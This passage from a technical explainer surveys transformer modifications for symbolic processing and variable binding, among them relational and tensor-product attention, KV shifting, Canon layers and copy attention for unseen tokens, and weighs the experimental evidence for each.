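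Smolensky and colleagues report no experiments with their proposal, which they call "rather heavy-handed and naive", and nobody appears to have published a working version. There is some evidence for parts of it. They cite work by Csordás and colleagues, who made attention more selective and found that models generalized better to more deeply nested problems. Another precedent is the Differentiable Tree Machine, in which a neural network chooses among fixed operations on tree structures. The closest existing model may be the Dual Attention Transformer from *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory* (2024). It also has two kinds of attention, but they separate information about objects from information about relations, rather than formal processing from ordinary processing.

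The design also leaves open how a Semi-formal Transformer trained on ordinary text would discover useful variables. In the hand-written network, people chose the variables and their possible values. Choosing exactly one value is an abrupt step that gradual training handles poorly, and the penalty doesn't make it gradual because it affects only where the formal heads attend.

### A trained circuit that rearranges symbols

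A small transformer can learn to rearrange symbols without any of this built-in structure. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, worked out how one such model does it. Their prompts assigned colors to symbols and showed what made-up functions do. In this shortened example, S is a function:

```
A S B = ?
D = pink    A = red    B = blue
B S D = pink blue pink
```

In the last line, pink is the color of D, the third symbol on the left, and blue is the color of B, the first symbol. So S gives the color of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again. For A S B, the answer is blue red blue.

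The model had an encoder, which reads the prompt in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each had two layers with eight heads per layer. After training on 10,000 prompts, it was 94% accurate on 2,000 new ones. The new prompts could reuse a function or a color assignment from training, but not the whole combination.

Tang and colleagues traced the answer back through the heads and found three steps:

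1. **Unbind.** In the example of S, each color attends to its symbol and to S. Pink finds D's position and S's position, and the difference between them indicates that D is third.
2. **Rebind.** In "B = blue", B attends to the B in the question and picks up its place there, which is third. Blue then attends to B and picks up the same place. Red gets "first" from A in the same way.
3. **Produce.** To write the first color, the decoder attends to the first color in the example of S, which is pink, and picks up "third". The output head uses this as its query, matches it with the key at blue and copies blue.

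The decoder repeats the third step for each color. This resembles how GEN starts a new field. In both cases, the example determines which place comes next, and a head then finds the new symbol with the same place and copies it.

If the model uses positions in this way, swapping them should change the answer. Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B where it enters the second step and left the decoder's queries unchanged. The output head then attended to blue where it should have attended to red, and vice versa. Random changes to the positions had no such systematic effect.

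The effect on the final answer was weaker, with accuracy falling from 94% to 76%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads that do similar work, and found that removing any single head made little difference. The experiment is good evidence that the output head uses these places, but the circuit they describe controls only part of the answer. Removing either of the two heads that supply the positions destroyed the information about places, but nobody has shown that the model subtracts one position from the other, so that detail of the first step is still a hypothesis.

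The same mechanism developed in a second model with three layers in each half and fewer heads per layer. Its functions took up to five symbols and produced up to 16 colors, and it was 96% accurate.

Both models learned a narrower method than the one in PARSE. When Tang and colleagues moved the function from the middle to the front, so that "A S B" became "S A B", accuracy fell to chance. The model had learned that the second symbol is always the function, while PARSE finds the fixed tokens by checking which ones repeat. The model also moved only single colors, so it never had to find where a phrase begins and ends. No function used the output of another, although Tang and colleagues call the task function composition.

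Classifiers trained on the model's activations also couldn't tell which function a prompt contained. Large language models, by contrast, have function vectors that represent tasks learned in training. Here the functions were arbitrary and the model could get the order of the colors directly from the example, so it had little need for a separate description of each function.

Evidence from large models covers only parts of this process. Llama-3-70B-Instruct looks up a drink by its order number in a way that resembles the third step, and experiments by McCoy and colleagues suggest that large models store words together with their roles. Neither result shows which heads would move a whole phrase to a new place. Smolensky and colleagues suggest looking for heads whose attention matches that of a particular rule, and for a part of the residual stream that is the same for every token in a phrase.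 They expect a trained model to combine several rules in one layer, since their trained transformers learned the task with only six layers.

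## Adding heads that carry relations or roles

The Semi-formal Transformer is still only a proposal, but researchers have built and trained models with narrower changes to the heads. In the Abstractor, a head's message describes how tokens relate and leaves out the tokens themselves. The TP-Transformer keeps the ordinary message and multiplies it by a role when it arrives.

### Sending a symbol instead of a token

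Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, kept the usual comparison between tokens but replaced the values with learned vectors that they call symbols:

ordinary attention: output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)

relational cross-attention: output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, v(xⱼ) is the value of the token at j, and sⱼ is the symbol for j. In the simplest version, s₁ goes with the first position, s₂ with the second, and so on, whatever tokens are there.

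Suppose identical tokens have an attention score of 5 and different tokens a score of 0. In "iac ilege iac", the third token then gives about half its attention to the first token, half to itself and almost none to the second. The table shows the head's output at the third token, leaving out the tiny remainder and assuming that an ordinary value contains only the token:

| Example | Rule | Ordinary head | Relational cross-attention |
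|---|---|---|---|
| iac ilege iac | ABA | v(iac) | ½s₁ + ½s₃ |
| ilege iac iac | ABB | v(iac) | ½s₂ + ½s₃ |
| ptest yi ptest | ABA | v(ptest) | ½s₁ + ½s₃ |

The ordinary head gives the same output for the first two rows, although their rules differ. With symbols, the output depends only on the rule, not on the tokens. The symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama seem to do much the same thing without a special architecture.

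*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) calls the general principle a relational bottleneck. Only comparisons between tokens get through the bottleneck, so later layers can't learn rules about particular tokens. But the output also no longer contains "iac" or "ks", so a model that has to complete the pattern still needs an ordinary head to copy the answer.

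Altabaa and colleagues also tried symbols that the model selects from a learned library according to each token's features. These symbols carry some information about the token, but tokens of the same type can share one. The team also made the softmax optional. The softmax turns scores of 5, 5, 5 and scores of 0, 0, 0 into the same weights, so the weights can fail to show whether everything matches or nothing does.

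### Sorting objects with less data

The clearest test was a sorting task with 48 objects. Each object had two attributes, one with four possible values and the other with 12. The values were random vectors, and their order was arbitrary. Given ten shuffled objects, the model had to list their positions in sorted order. Comparisons were enough for this because the model never had to output an object.

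The Abstractor learned this from far fewer examples than a standard transformer, even though it had fewer weights (about 387,000 against 470,000). It also beat a control model with the same structure that used ordinary values in place of symbols, which links the gain to the symbols rather than to the extra module. Altabaa and colleagues also tried first training the Abstractor and the transformer on 3,000 examples with a different order for the first attribute. This helped the Abstractor learn the original task faster but did not help the transformer.

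They also passed the test objects through a random matrix, and the Abstractor performed better than the transformer. They attribute this to random matrices roughly preserving dot products in high dimensions. That only partly explains the result, because the objects had just 12 dimensions and the model applies its own learned matrices before comparing the objects.

Most tasks require information about the objects as well as the relations between them. For five kinds of math problem, Altabaa and colleagues let the decoder read from both an ordinary encoder and an Abstractor. This model did better on all five than a standard transformer, even one enlarged to about the same number of weights. The measure was lenient because it scored how well the models predicted each character of the answer when given all the correct characters before it.

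### Multiplying the message by a role

Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, added a fourth vector to the query, key and value. Each head computes this role vector, r, from the position that receives the message:

output at i = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) ⊙ rᵢ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The head retrieves a filler as usual and binds it to the role rᵢ. An output matrix then writes the result into the residual stream, where it is added to the bindings from the other heads.

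Dhayalkar treats the keys of an ordinary head as roles, but a key only affects where the head reads and doesn't appear in the head's output. In the TP-Transformer, the role becomes part of the head's output, so later layers can use it.

Schlag and colleagues illustrate the benefit with (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). In the first expression, suppose a attends to b and c attends to d, and a later position then attends equally to a and c. If the layers contain only attention, the later position receives a sum in which b and d have no link to a or c, and the second expression gives the same sum. With roles, the parts that come from b and d are:

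first expression: b ⊙ r_a + d ⊙ r_c

second expression: d ⊙ r_a + b ⊙ r_c

The difference between them is (b − d) ⊙ (r_a − r_c), so they are distinct if there is at least one entry where both the fillers and the roles differ. Standard transformers can also avoid the ambiguity in other ways, such as using an MLP to combine a and b before the next layer reads them. The example shows that the ambiguity can occur, but trained transformers don't necessarily have it.

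Entry-by-entry multiplication keeps only the diagonal of Smolensky's tensor product. Let the fillers be b = (2, 1) and d = (1, 3), and the roles be r_a = (1, 0) and r_c = (0, 1). Multiplying b by r_a and d by r_c, then adding the results, gives (2, 3). Swapping the roles gives (1, 1), so the two expressions are easy to tell apart. But (2, 3) contains only one number from each filler, while the full tensor product would keep all four. Schlag and colleagues expected the full product to work better, but it required too much computation for them to use.

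They trained their models on 120 million math problems of 56 kinds, from arithmetic to calculus. An answer counted only if every character was right. "Extrapolation" problems go beyond the range of the training data, for instance with larger numbers:

| Model | Weights | Similar problems | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 44.2 million | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9% | 54.7% |
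| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 79.0% | 54.7% |

The full-sized model scored almost six points above the previous record of 76%. But Schlag and colleagues had already gained 3.5 of those points by training a larger standard transformer for longer. Version B, the fairest comparison by size, gained one point on similar problems and lost about one on extrapolation. Version C is more impressive because it nearly matched the standard model with a third fewer weights. Each model has only one score, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

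The average also hides large differences between kinds of problem. On mixed arithmetic, *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports about 83% for the TP-Transformer and 61% for a standard transformer with the same number of layers and heads. Schlag and colleagues looked for interpretable roles in the same kind of problem. They sorted one head's role vectors into 20 clusters, and some clusters separated digits in numerators from digits in denominators. When one fraction was divided by another, a number in the second fraction's denominator was grouped with the numerators, which is correct because simplifying moves it to the numerator.

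### From roles to gates

A very similar multiplication has since worked in much larger models, although its designers don't describe it as binding. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate:

output at i = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) ⊙ sigmoid(xᵢW)

Like the role vector, the gate comes from the receiving position and acts before the output matrix. But the gate can only reduce parts of the message, because the sigmoid keeps every entry between 0 and 1.

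In a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them used per token, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding the same number of parameters as extra query heads lowered it only to 5.95. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity less, from 6.18 to 6.13, when the models with and without it had the same total number of parameters.

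Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to the gate's nonlinearity and to its values often being close to zero, which lets a head send almost nothing. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average without gates and 4.8% with them. Another result also suggests that binding is not the main reason for the gain. A gate with a single number per head achieved almost 90% of the improvement, reaching a perplexity of 5.79, even though one number can strengthen or weaken a message but is a poor label for a role.

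*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) instead keeps the whole tensor product. It represents an object as a sum of bindings, such as color with yellow and shape with triangle. A head weights each stored object by how well it matches a request such as "color: yellow", reads out the value of another role, such as shape, and binds that value to a new role.

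The test was to change one property of an object and keep the rest, with some combinations, such as red squares, missing from training. On the missing combinations, one layer of this attention had a lower error than one layer of ordinary attention, even when two properties affected each other. The experiment shows that a head can recombine roles and fillers once it has them, but the researchers supplied the properties by hand, and a language model would have to find them in the text. It also isn't known whether the advantage would hold in a model with several layers.

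### Relational heads beside ordinary heads

The Abstractor is a separate module, and its original form doesn't fit a model that only predicts the next token. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, solved this with the Dual Attention Transformer, which has two kinds of heads in every layer. Ordinary heads, which they call sensory, send the features of the tokens they attend to. Relational heads send this instead:

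message from j to i = r(xᵢ, xⱼ)W_r + sⱼW_s

The vector r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a list of dot products, each comparing the two tokens in a different respect. The symbol sⱼ identifies the token that xᵢ is compared with. The matrices W_r and W_s convert r(xᵢ, xⱼ) and sⱼ to the same size so that they can be added. The attention weights come from a separate set of queries and keys, so a head can attend to a token because it is nearby and then output how similar its meaning is. In the Abstractor, the comparison that determines the attention weights is also the relation.

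Each group of heads has its own output matrix, and the layer concatenates the two results. If 8 of 16 heads are relational, they supply half of the entries in the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The MLP that follows can then combine the two kinds of information.

The dual model needed fewer training examples than standard transformers of similar or larger size on small picture puzzles that ask, for example, whether two rows of shapes follow the same pattern. CoRelNet, a model that passes on only a table of comparisons, did slightly better still, but unlike the dual model, it can't be used for language.

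The dual model also did better on math, but some of its gains are hard to interpret. On expanding polynomials, a four-layer dual model with 1.43 million parameters got 91.4% of characters right, compared with 89.2% for a standard model with 1.7 million. On linear equations, the dual model scored 73.1% and the standard model 53.2%. But a standard model with only two layers reached 64.0%, so the deeper one may have trained badly. In image recognition, the dual model scored 89.7% on the CIFAR-10 dataset and the standard one 86.4%, again with fewer parameters.

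### Smaller gains in larger language models

For language, Altabaa and Lafferty trained models of three sizes on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The dual models were 2–3% smaller than the standard ones:

| Approximate size | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, dual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
| 750 million | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

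The gain shrank by more than two thirds as the models grew, though three sizes are too few to predict whether it would disappear. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less data per parameter. But if lack of data had held them back, a design that needs less data should have helped them more. The relational heads also ran more slowly because they lacked the optimized software that exists for ordinary attention.

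In a smaller experiment on simple children's stories, Altabaa and Lafferty replaced their relational heads with Abstractor-style heads, which send only symbols. This model did no better than a standard transformer with the same number of heads.

Small networks can develop symbolic mechanisms without special heads if their training data are varied enough, as *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* found for ABA patterns. Relational heads should therefore be most useful when data are scarce. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, tested them in the BabyLM challenge, where models learn from only 10 million or 100 million words. With 10 million words, their best dual model chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 70.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for their best standard transformer. The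 gains were largest for sentence structure, such as subject-verb agreement.

This time, heads that send only symbols did as well as the full relational heads. One possible reason for the conflict with the result on children's stories is that Brasoveanu and colleagues used the raw comparison scores in these heads, without a softmax. They also measured grammar, while Altabaa and Lafferty had measured prediction error. With 100 million words, the full relational heads did better on six of seven benchmarks in one matched pair of models, but in another comparison their training failed.

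The gain of 2.5 points may not come entirely from the relational heads, since the two kinds of model also differed in their MLPs and starting weights. Grammar scores were highest with six relational and six ordinary heads and tended to fall as the relational share grew beyond that, perhaps because each added relational head replaced an ordinary one.

The benchmark closest to variable binding is entity tracking, which tests whether a model can follow objects and their changing states through a text. Three dual models trained on 100 million words with different random seeds scored 20.8, 20.8 and 33.6. The official GPT-2 baseline scored 16.9, but it was smaller and used a different training method. Because the scores vary so much between seeds and there is no matched standard model, we can't tell from them whether relational heads improve entity tracking.

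## Shifting keys and values by one position to make induction easier

A standard induction circuit needs two layers because an earlier head has to add information about the preceding token to each key. If each key also includes part of the key before it, one layer is enough.

Take the text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", with one token per word. Suppose different words have orthogonal keys and the query at the final "Mrs" gives a full match a score of 10. The table shows how the scores change as each position mixes in more of the previous key:

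| Share of the previous key | Score at first "Mrs" | Score at "Dursley" | Score at "saw" | Score at final "Mrs" | Attention to "Dursley" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.995 |

With ordinary keys, the head attends to the two occurrences of "Mrs". When 80% of each key comes from the previous word, the key at "Dursley" is mostly "Mrs", so the head attends there. The value at that position is still "Dursley", and the head copies it. An even mixture doesn't work because the head can't distinguish a word from the one after it.

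### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues used this change to test their hypothesis that induction heads produce most in-context learning. In their "smeared key" models, the key at position j becomes

σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own number α, and the sigmoid σ keeps the share between 0 and 1. A head that doesn't need the previous key can therefore learn to ignore it.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, smearing should produce the sudden improvement in one-layer models and might make it come earlier in deeper ones. If they are only one of several major sources, some of the improvement in deeper models might come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, one-layer models improved, and models with two or more layers improved earlier than usual.

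Olsson and colleagues still rated this evidence as weak for large models. Smearing also isn't specific to induction, since other kinds of heads could use a key that describes two neighboring tokens.

### KV shifting attention

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, applied the same idea to values:

new key at j = α₁kⱼ + α₂kⱼ₋₁

new value at j = β₁vⱼ + β₂vⱼ₋₁

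The four weights are the only new parameters for each pair of key and value projections. They start between 0 and 1, with α₁ + α₂ = 1 and β₁ + β₂ = 1, but training can move them anywhere, including below zero.

With α₂ = β₁ = 1 and the other two weights at 0, the head matches the previous token and copies the current one, which is induction in a single layer. The opposite setting finds a token and copies the one before it. The key for "Mrs" moves forward to the next token, instead of that token's value moving back to "Mrs", because a model that has only processed the text up to "Mrs" doesn't have that value yet.

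Shifting may also save width. In the two-layer circuit, the residual stream at "Dursley" has to hold both "Dursley" and "Mrs" until the second layer reads them. Xu and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer of width 2d that approximates an ideal induction head, and prove that one layer of KV shifting attention with width d can match the ideal head exactly. But they acknowledge that both results only show that these widths are sufficient, so an ordinary transformer may not need the extra width.

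Xu and colleagues' experiments with random sequences support the claim about depth. One ordinary layer had trouble learning induction, while two learned it perfectly. One layer with shifting also learned it perfectly, much faster than the two ordinary layers and with half the parameters. Increasing the number of ordinary layers to four didn't speed up learning. When the width was cut from 1,024 to 8, the two-layer ordinary model did much worse than the single shifted layer.

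They then trained language models with 2.9 and 19 billion parameters, each alongside a standard model of the same size. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks and the score on one of them, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Average, standard | Average, KV shifting | MMLU, standard | MMLU, KV shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
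| 2.9 billion | 340 billion | 32.5 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 |
| 2.9 billion | 500 billion | 36.5 | 38.6 | 37.3 | 40.9 |
| 19 billion | 160 billion | 36.4 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 42.9 |
| 19 billion | 200 billion | 38.1 | 38.8 | 42.7 | 43.3 |

The smaller model with shifting needed 340 billion tokens to reach the average that the standard model reached at 500 billion. Shifting adds very little computation, so this is close to a comparison at matched compute. But each row compares single training runs on private data, and the gap narrowed with more training at both sizes.

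The training loss is more convincing. Xu and colleagues trained five pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models with different random seeds, and the shifted model had the lower loss in every pair. Some of the gain may come from more stable training. At a very high learning rate, the standard model's training failed with all five seeds, while the shifted model's never did. Shifting also lowered the loss more in the 2.9-billion-parameter models than in the 19-billion-parameter ones, which Xu and colleagues think is partly because the smaller models used a higher learning rate.

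### Short convolutions and Canon layers

KV shifting is a very small convolution, meaning a weighted sum over neighboring positions. Short convolutions were already common in models that compress the text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token, such as the state-space models H3 and Mamba. Primer added them to the queries, keys and values of a transformer. These convolutions usually use separate weights for each vector entry, whereas KV shifting uses the same weights for a whole head.

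Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, generalized them into what the paper calls Canon layers, after the musical form in which a melody returns after a delay. A Canon layer changes the vector h at position t to

hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

The four w vectors are learned, and ⊙ again means multiplying entry by entry. Each transformer block can have Canon layers in four places: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP.

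A Canon layer can help with binding because it reaches back three tokens, while KV shifting reaches back only one. In "Bob has the map", KV shifting can add only "the" to the key at "map", but a Canon layer before attention can add "Bob", so a head can then look up Bob's object in a single layer. In "Bob still has the map", "Bob" is four tokens back, which is too far for one Canon layer but within reach of two in a row.

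Allen-Zhu tested simple copying with texts of 500 tokens. One ordinary layer needed a width of at least 128, and adding either a second layer or Canon layers reduced this to 16. One ordinary layer can therefore perform induction if it is wide enough. It can do this by collecting most of the text at one position and using the MLP for the lookup.

The gains were larger on long chains. In one task, the prompt listed pairs that each linked an item to its successor, and the model had to name the item several steps after a given one. A 12-layer transformer trained on chains of up to eight steps was almost always wrong at four steps. With Canon layers, it was right more than half the time at eight steps.

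### Gains at larger scale

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested Canon layers in ordinary language models. The table shows results after one trillion training tokens, with the best of two learning rates for each score. The last column shows how much sooner the Canon model reached the standard model's final MMLU score:

| Parameters | MMLU, standard | MMLU, Canon | Tokens saved |
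|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 44.5 | 47.0 | About 25% |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 56.1 | About 32% |
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 62.4 | About 28% |

Canon layers add less than 0.2% to the parameters, but the first implementation made each training step about 13% slower. A faster implementation added 2.1–3.3% to the step time in a test on a 4-billion-parameter model. If the 8-billion-parameter model had the same overhead, training it on 28% fewer tokens would take about 25% less time.

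These results don't isolate the effect of the Canon layers, because the Canon models also applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. In the earlier synthetic tasks, Canon layers helped even with full rotary encoding, so the change in encoding is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The gains from Canon layers were hard to see in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, where changing only the random seed or the order of the data could move benchmark scores by 2–4 points. This is a reason to be cautious about the KV shifting benchmarks, where the final average rose by 2.1 points in the smaller model and 0.8 in the larger one. The KV shifting models were larger and trained on more data, so their scores may be less noisy, but each comparison used only one pair of runs.

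### Released models

Several models released in 2025 and 2026 contain short convolutions. Falcon-H1 (2025) combines attention with Mamba2 layers, and Qwen3-Next (2025) combines it with Gated DeltaNet layers. Both layer types normally include a short convolution.

Some newer models that rely on attention throughout also use short convolutions. Inkling, a transformer with 975 billion parameters that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, applies them to the keys and values, and to the outputs of attention and the MLPs before these rejoin the residual stream. Marin 535B-A23B, another open model from 2026, applies them to the keys and to the same outputs. Short convolutions are still unusual in transformers. Raschka, who compares the architectures of new models, lists Inkling's among the details that appear less often.

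Inkling's benchmark scores don't show how much the convolutions helped, because the model differs from others in many ways. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, the convolutions are meant to handle local work so that attention and the MLPs don't have to, which is a broader aim than making induction easier.

### Induction or local mixing?

The weights that Xu and colleagues found after training suggest that few heads use the shift for induction. Their 2.9-billion-parameter model had 128 key-value pairs:

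| | Larger weight on current value | Larger weight on previous value |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger weight on current key** | 50 | 9 |
| **Larger weight on previous key** | 17 | 52 |

Induction needs the previous key and the current value, a combination that only 17 pairs favored. The random starting weights would put about 32 pairs in each cell, so training moved heads away from the induction setting. Most pairs ended up taking the key and the value mainly from the same token, as an ordinary head does. But a model may need only a few induction heads, and the table doesn't show the sign or size of the weights.

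Two other experiments fit the induction explanation better. KV shifting didn't help models learn fixed three-token sequences, which they can memorize without looking back for a repetition. Extending the shift to two or three previous tokens didn't improve language modeling either, though a wider window might have helped if KV shifting worked through general local mixing.

However, KV shifting may be a poor way to mix more than two tokens. It multiplies every entry of a key by the same number, so tokens at different distances are hard to separate once their keys have been added together. Allen-Zhu found that this kind of mixing can make a model worse, but that giving each entry its own weight works well, even if the weights are random and fixed.

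The strongest evidence that Canon layers help with more than induction comes from placing them in different parts of the model. If they helped only by replacing previous-token heads, putting them in just the first block should give nearly the full gain, because their output stays in the residual stream. On the chain task, it gave only a small fraction of the gain. Canon layers still helped substantially when they were placed before attention and in and around the MLPs, but not inside attention. In some cases, models learned one-step lookups equally fast with and without Canon layers, and the advantage appeared only on longer chains.

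Allen-Zhu argues that Canon layers make it easier to learn long chains by building on short ones. To extend a chain by a step, a model has to store, at earlier tokens, information that it didn't need for the shorter chain. In this account, a direct link between neighboring tokens lets the training signal reach those positions before attention has learned which tokens to attend to. The learning curves are consistent with this explanation but don't measure the training signal directly.

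Models without attention provide further evidence that local mixing helps. Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to three such designs that already had a short convolution. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average benchmark score rose by 2.8 points in gated linear attention, the simplest design, and by 1.4 in Gated DeltaNet, but didn't change in Mamba2. The gain was largest where the original design seemed to do the least local mixing. At 8 billion parameters, however, all three changes were less than half a point.

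The Canon version did much better than the standard transformer on a lookup test, but a change in position encoding, rather than easier induction, may explain much of the difference. The model read five people's birth years, mixed with about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, and had to give the first person's year. At 1.3 billion parameters, the standard transformer was 39.8% accurate and the Canon version was 93.1% accurate. The position encoding may matter here because these prompts could exceed the 4,096 tokens that the models saw in training. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, both 8-billion-parameter transformers were over 97% accurate.

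Canon layers also didn't make two-step lookups reliable in ordinary language models. The models read that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, then had to give Bob's birth year. With three possible years, both 8-billion-parameter transformers were right only about half the time, and smaller ones were close to chance.

A more direct test would compare models that shift only their keys with models that mix neighboring tokens only in the MLPs, using the same amount of computation. Researchers could then measure the loss separately on tokens that continue a repeated sequence and on all other tokens. If induction is responsible for the gain from shifted keys, the gain should be concentrated on the repeated sequences, and ablating the induction heads should remove most of it.

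## Copying variable names never seen in training

The transformers that Smolensky and colleagues trained almost always failed at swapping phrases made of uppercase tokens, even though those tokens had occurred in simpler training prompts. Tokens that never occur in training are harder still. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained small transformers on logic problems and then replaced one of the names with an unseen token, written here as U:

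```
Rules: If enchanting then U. If perfect then silly.
Facts: enchanting.
Query: U?
```

The correct answer is "yes", because the first rule makes U true. The model picked the right rule but wrote it as "If enchanting then perfect", continued from that version and answered "no". When U was among the facts, the model often left it out of its reasoning.

Reading a name and writing it are separate steps. A token enters the residual stream as a vector called its embedding, and a head can match two copies of an embedding even if the token never appeared in training. To write a token, the model computes a logit for every token, which is the dot product of the model's final vector and a second vector for that token, the unembedding. An unseen token is never the right next token in training, so training only pushes its logit down. A model can therefore learn a copying rule that works for any name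 and still learn not to write names that were absent from training.

### Pointing at the input

An early way around a fixed vocabulary was to let the network point at its input. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, needed this for geometry problems such as finding the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon around a set of points. The possible outputs are the points themselves, so their number varies from problem to problem. Their recurrent network gives each input position j a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

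uⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂d)

p(output is position j) = softmax(u)ⱼ

eⱼ is the network's state at position j, d is its state at the current output step, and v, W₁ and W₂ are learned. Ordinary attention uses these weights to average the input states, but this network uses the weights themselves as its output. After training on sets of 5 to 50 points, it found the exact polygon 69.6% of the time with 50 points, 50.3% with 100, and only 1.3% with 500, though its polygons for 500 points still covered 99.2% of the correct area.

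A pointer network can't output anything that is missing from its input, which is a problem for most text. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2016) therefore combined copying with ordinary generation. *Get To The Point* (2017) did the same for summarizing documents, with a simple mixture:

P(w) = g · P_vocab(w) + (1 − g) · (total attention to positions where w occurs)

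The network computes g, a number between 0 and 1, at every step. Suppose a document contains the name Quorble, which is outside the vocabulary, so its P_vocab is zero. If g is 0.3 and the name gets 90% of the attention, its probability is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) added a similar mixture to transformers, which helped the models combine familiar operations in new ways.

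### Labeling is easier than copying

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, showed that the difficulty depends on what the model has to output. In one of their tasks, the model reads a short program and gives a numerical label:

```
x=1; y=-1; print(x)    label: +1
x=1; y=-1; print(y)    label: -1
```

The test programs use variable names that never occurred in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a wide enough one-layer transformer can learn any labeling task of this kind from enough varied data, even if training changes only its last layer. They also proved that an MLP without attention fails however much data it gets. (Li and Webb's MLP, which completed ABA patterns, had seen all its test tokens in training.)

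In the simplest copying task, the input is one token and the output should be the same token. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and U = (0, 0, 1), the same vectors serve as unembeddings, and only A and B occur in training. A head can copy A and B perfectly if its output-value circuit keeps the first two entries of a vector and sets the third to zero. But this turns U into (0, 0, 0), which gives every token the same logit. Training changes the circuit mainly along the embeddings that occur in the data. In a wide model, random embeddings are nearly orthogonal, so learning to copy A and B barely helps the head copy U. The failure therefore gets worse as the embedding dimension grows.

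Boix-Adserà and colleagues' solution adds one trainable number b to each head. If W is the matrix of the output-value circuit, they replace it with

W + bI

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Training on A and B can now raise b, and this helps U as well. With b = 1, the head turns U into U.

They also added a scaled identity, aI, to the query-key circuit, which helps a head find tokens identical to the current one. These changes cut the data needed for several tasks by about a factor of ten. They also helped slightly with ordinary text, lowering GPT-2's perplexity on the larger of two Wikipedia datasets from 16.83 to 16.40 with 288 extra parameters.

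The proof about copying covers only the start of training, in a single attention layer with one input token. A deeper model also has to carry the unfamiliar embedding through many MLP layers, which may distort it.

### Copy attention

Lazić and colleagues bypass these layers with extra heads that they call copy attention. The heads that learn to copy in ordinary training pass a token through learned value and output matrices. A copy attention head has its own query and key matrices, but its values are the raw embeddings of the input tokens:

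Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) E

p(next token) = softmax(layernorm(Y + Z) Tᵀ)

Q and K come from the residual stream entering the last layer, and Y is the residual stream after that layer. E stacks the embeddings of the input tokens, and T is the embedding table, which these models also use for unembedding. Layernorm rescales a vector to a standard size.

In the example above, the model has written "If enchanting then" and should now write U. A copy attention head could do this in four steps:

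1. The residual stream at "then" indicates that the conclusion of the rule about "enchanting" comes next. The head turns this into a query.
2. The key at U in the list of rules indicates that this position holds that conclusion. The two match without any information about U itself.
3. The head attends to this position and returns U's raw embedding.
4. The model adds the embedding to its final vector, which raises U's logit.

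As an example with invented numbers, let the embeddings be (1, 0, 0) for "enchanting", (0, 1, 0) for "perfect" and (0, 0, 1) for U. The ordinary layers produce (0.1, 0.4, −0.2), so without copy attention the model would write "perfect". The copy head puts 0.9 of its attention on U and 0.1 on "enchanting", which adds (0.1, 0, 0.9). The sum is (0.2, 0.4, 0.7), so the model writes U. Layernorm changes the size of these numbers but not their order. If the ordinary layers had given U −0.6 instead of −0.2, the model would still have written "perfect", so copying works only if the ordinary layers don't put U's score too far below those of the other words.

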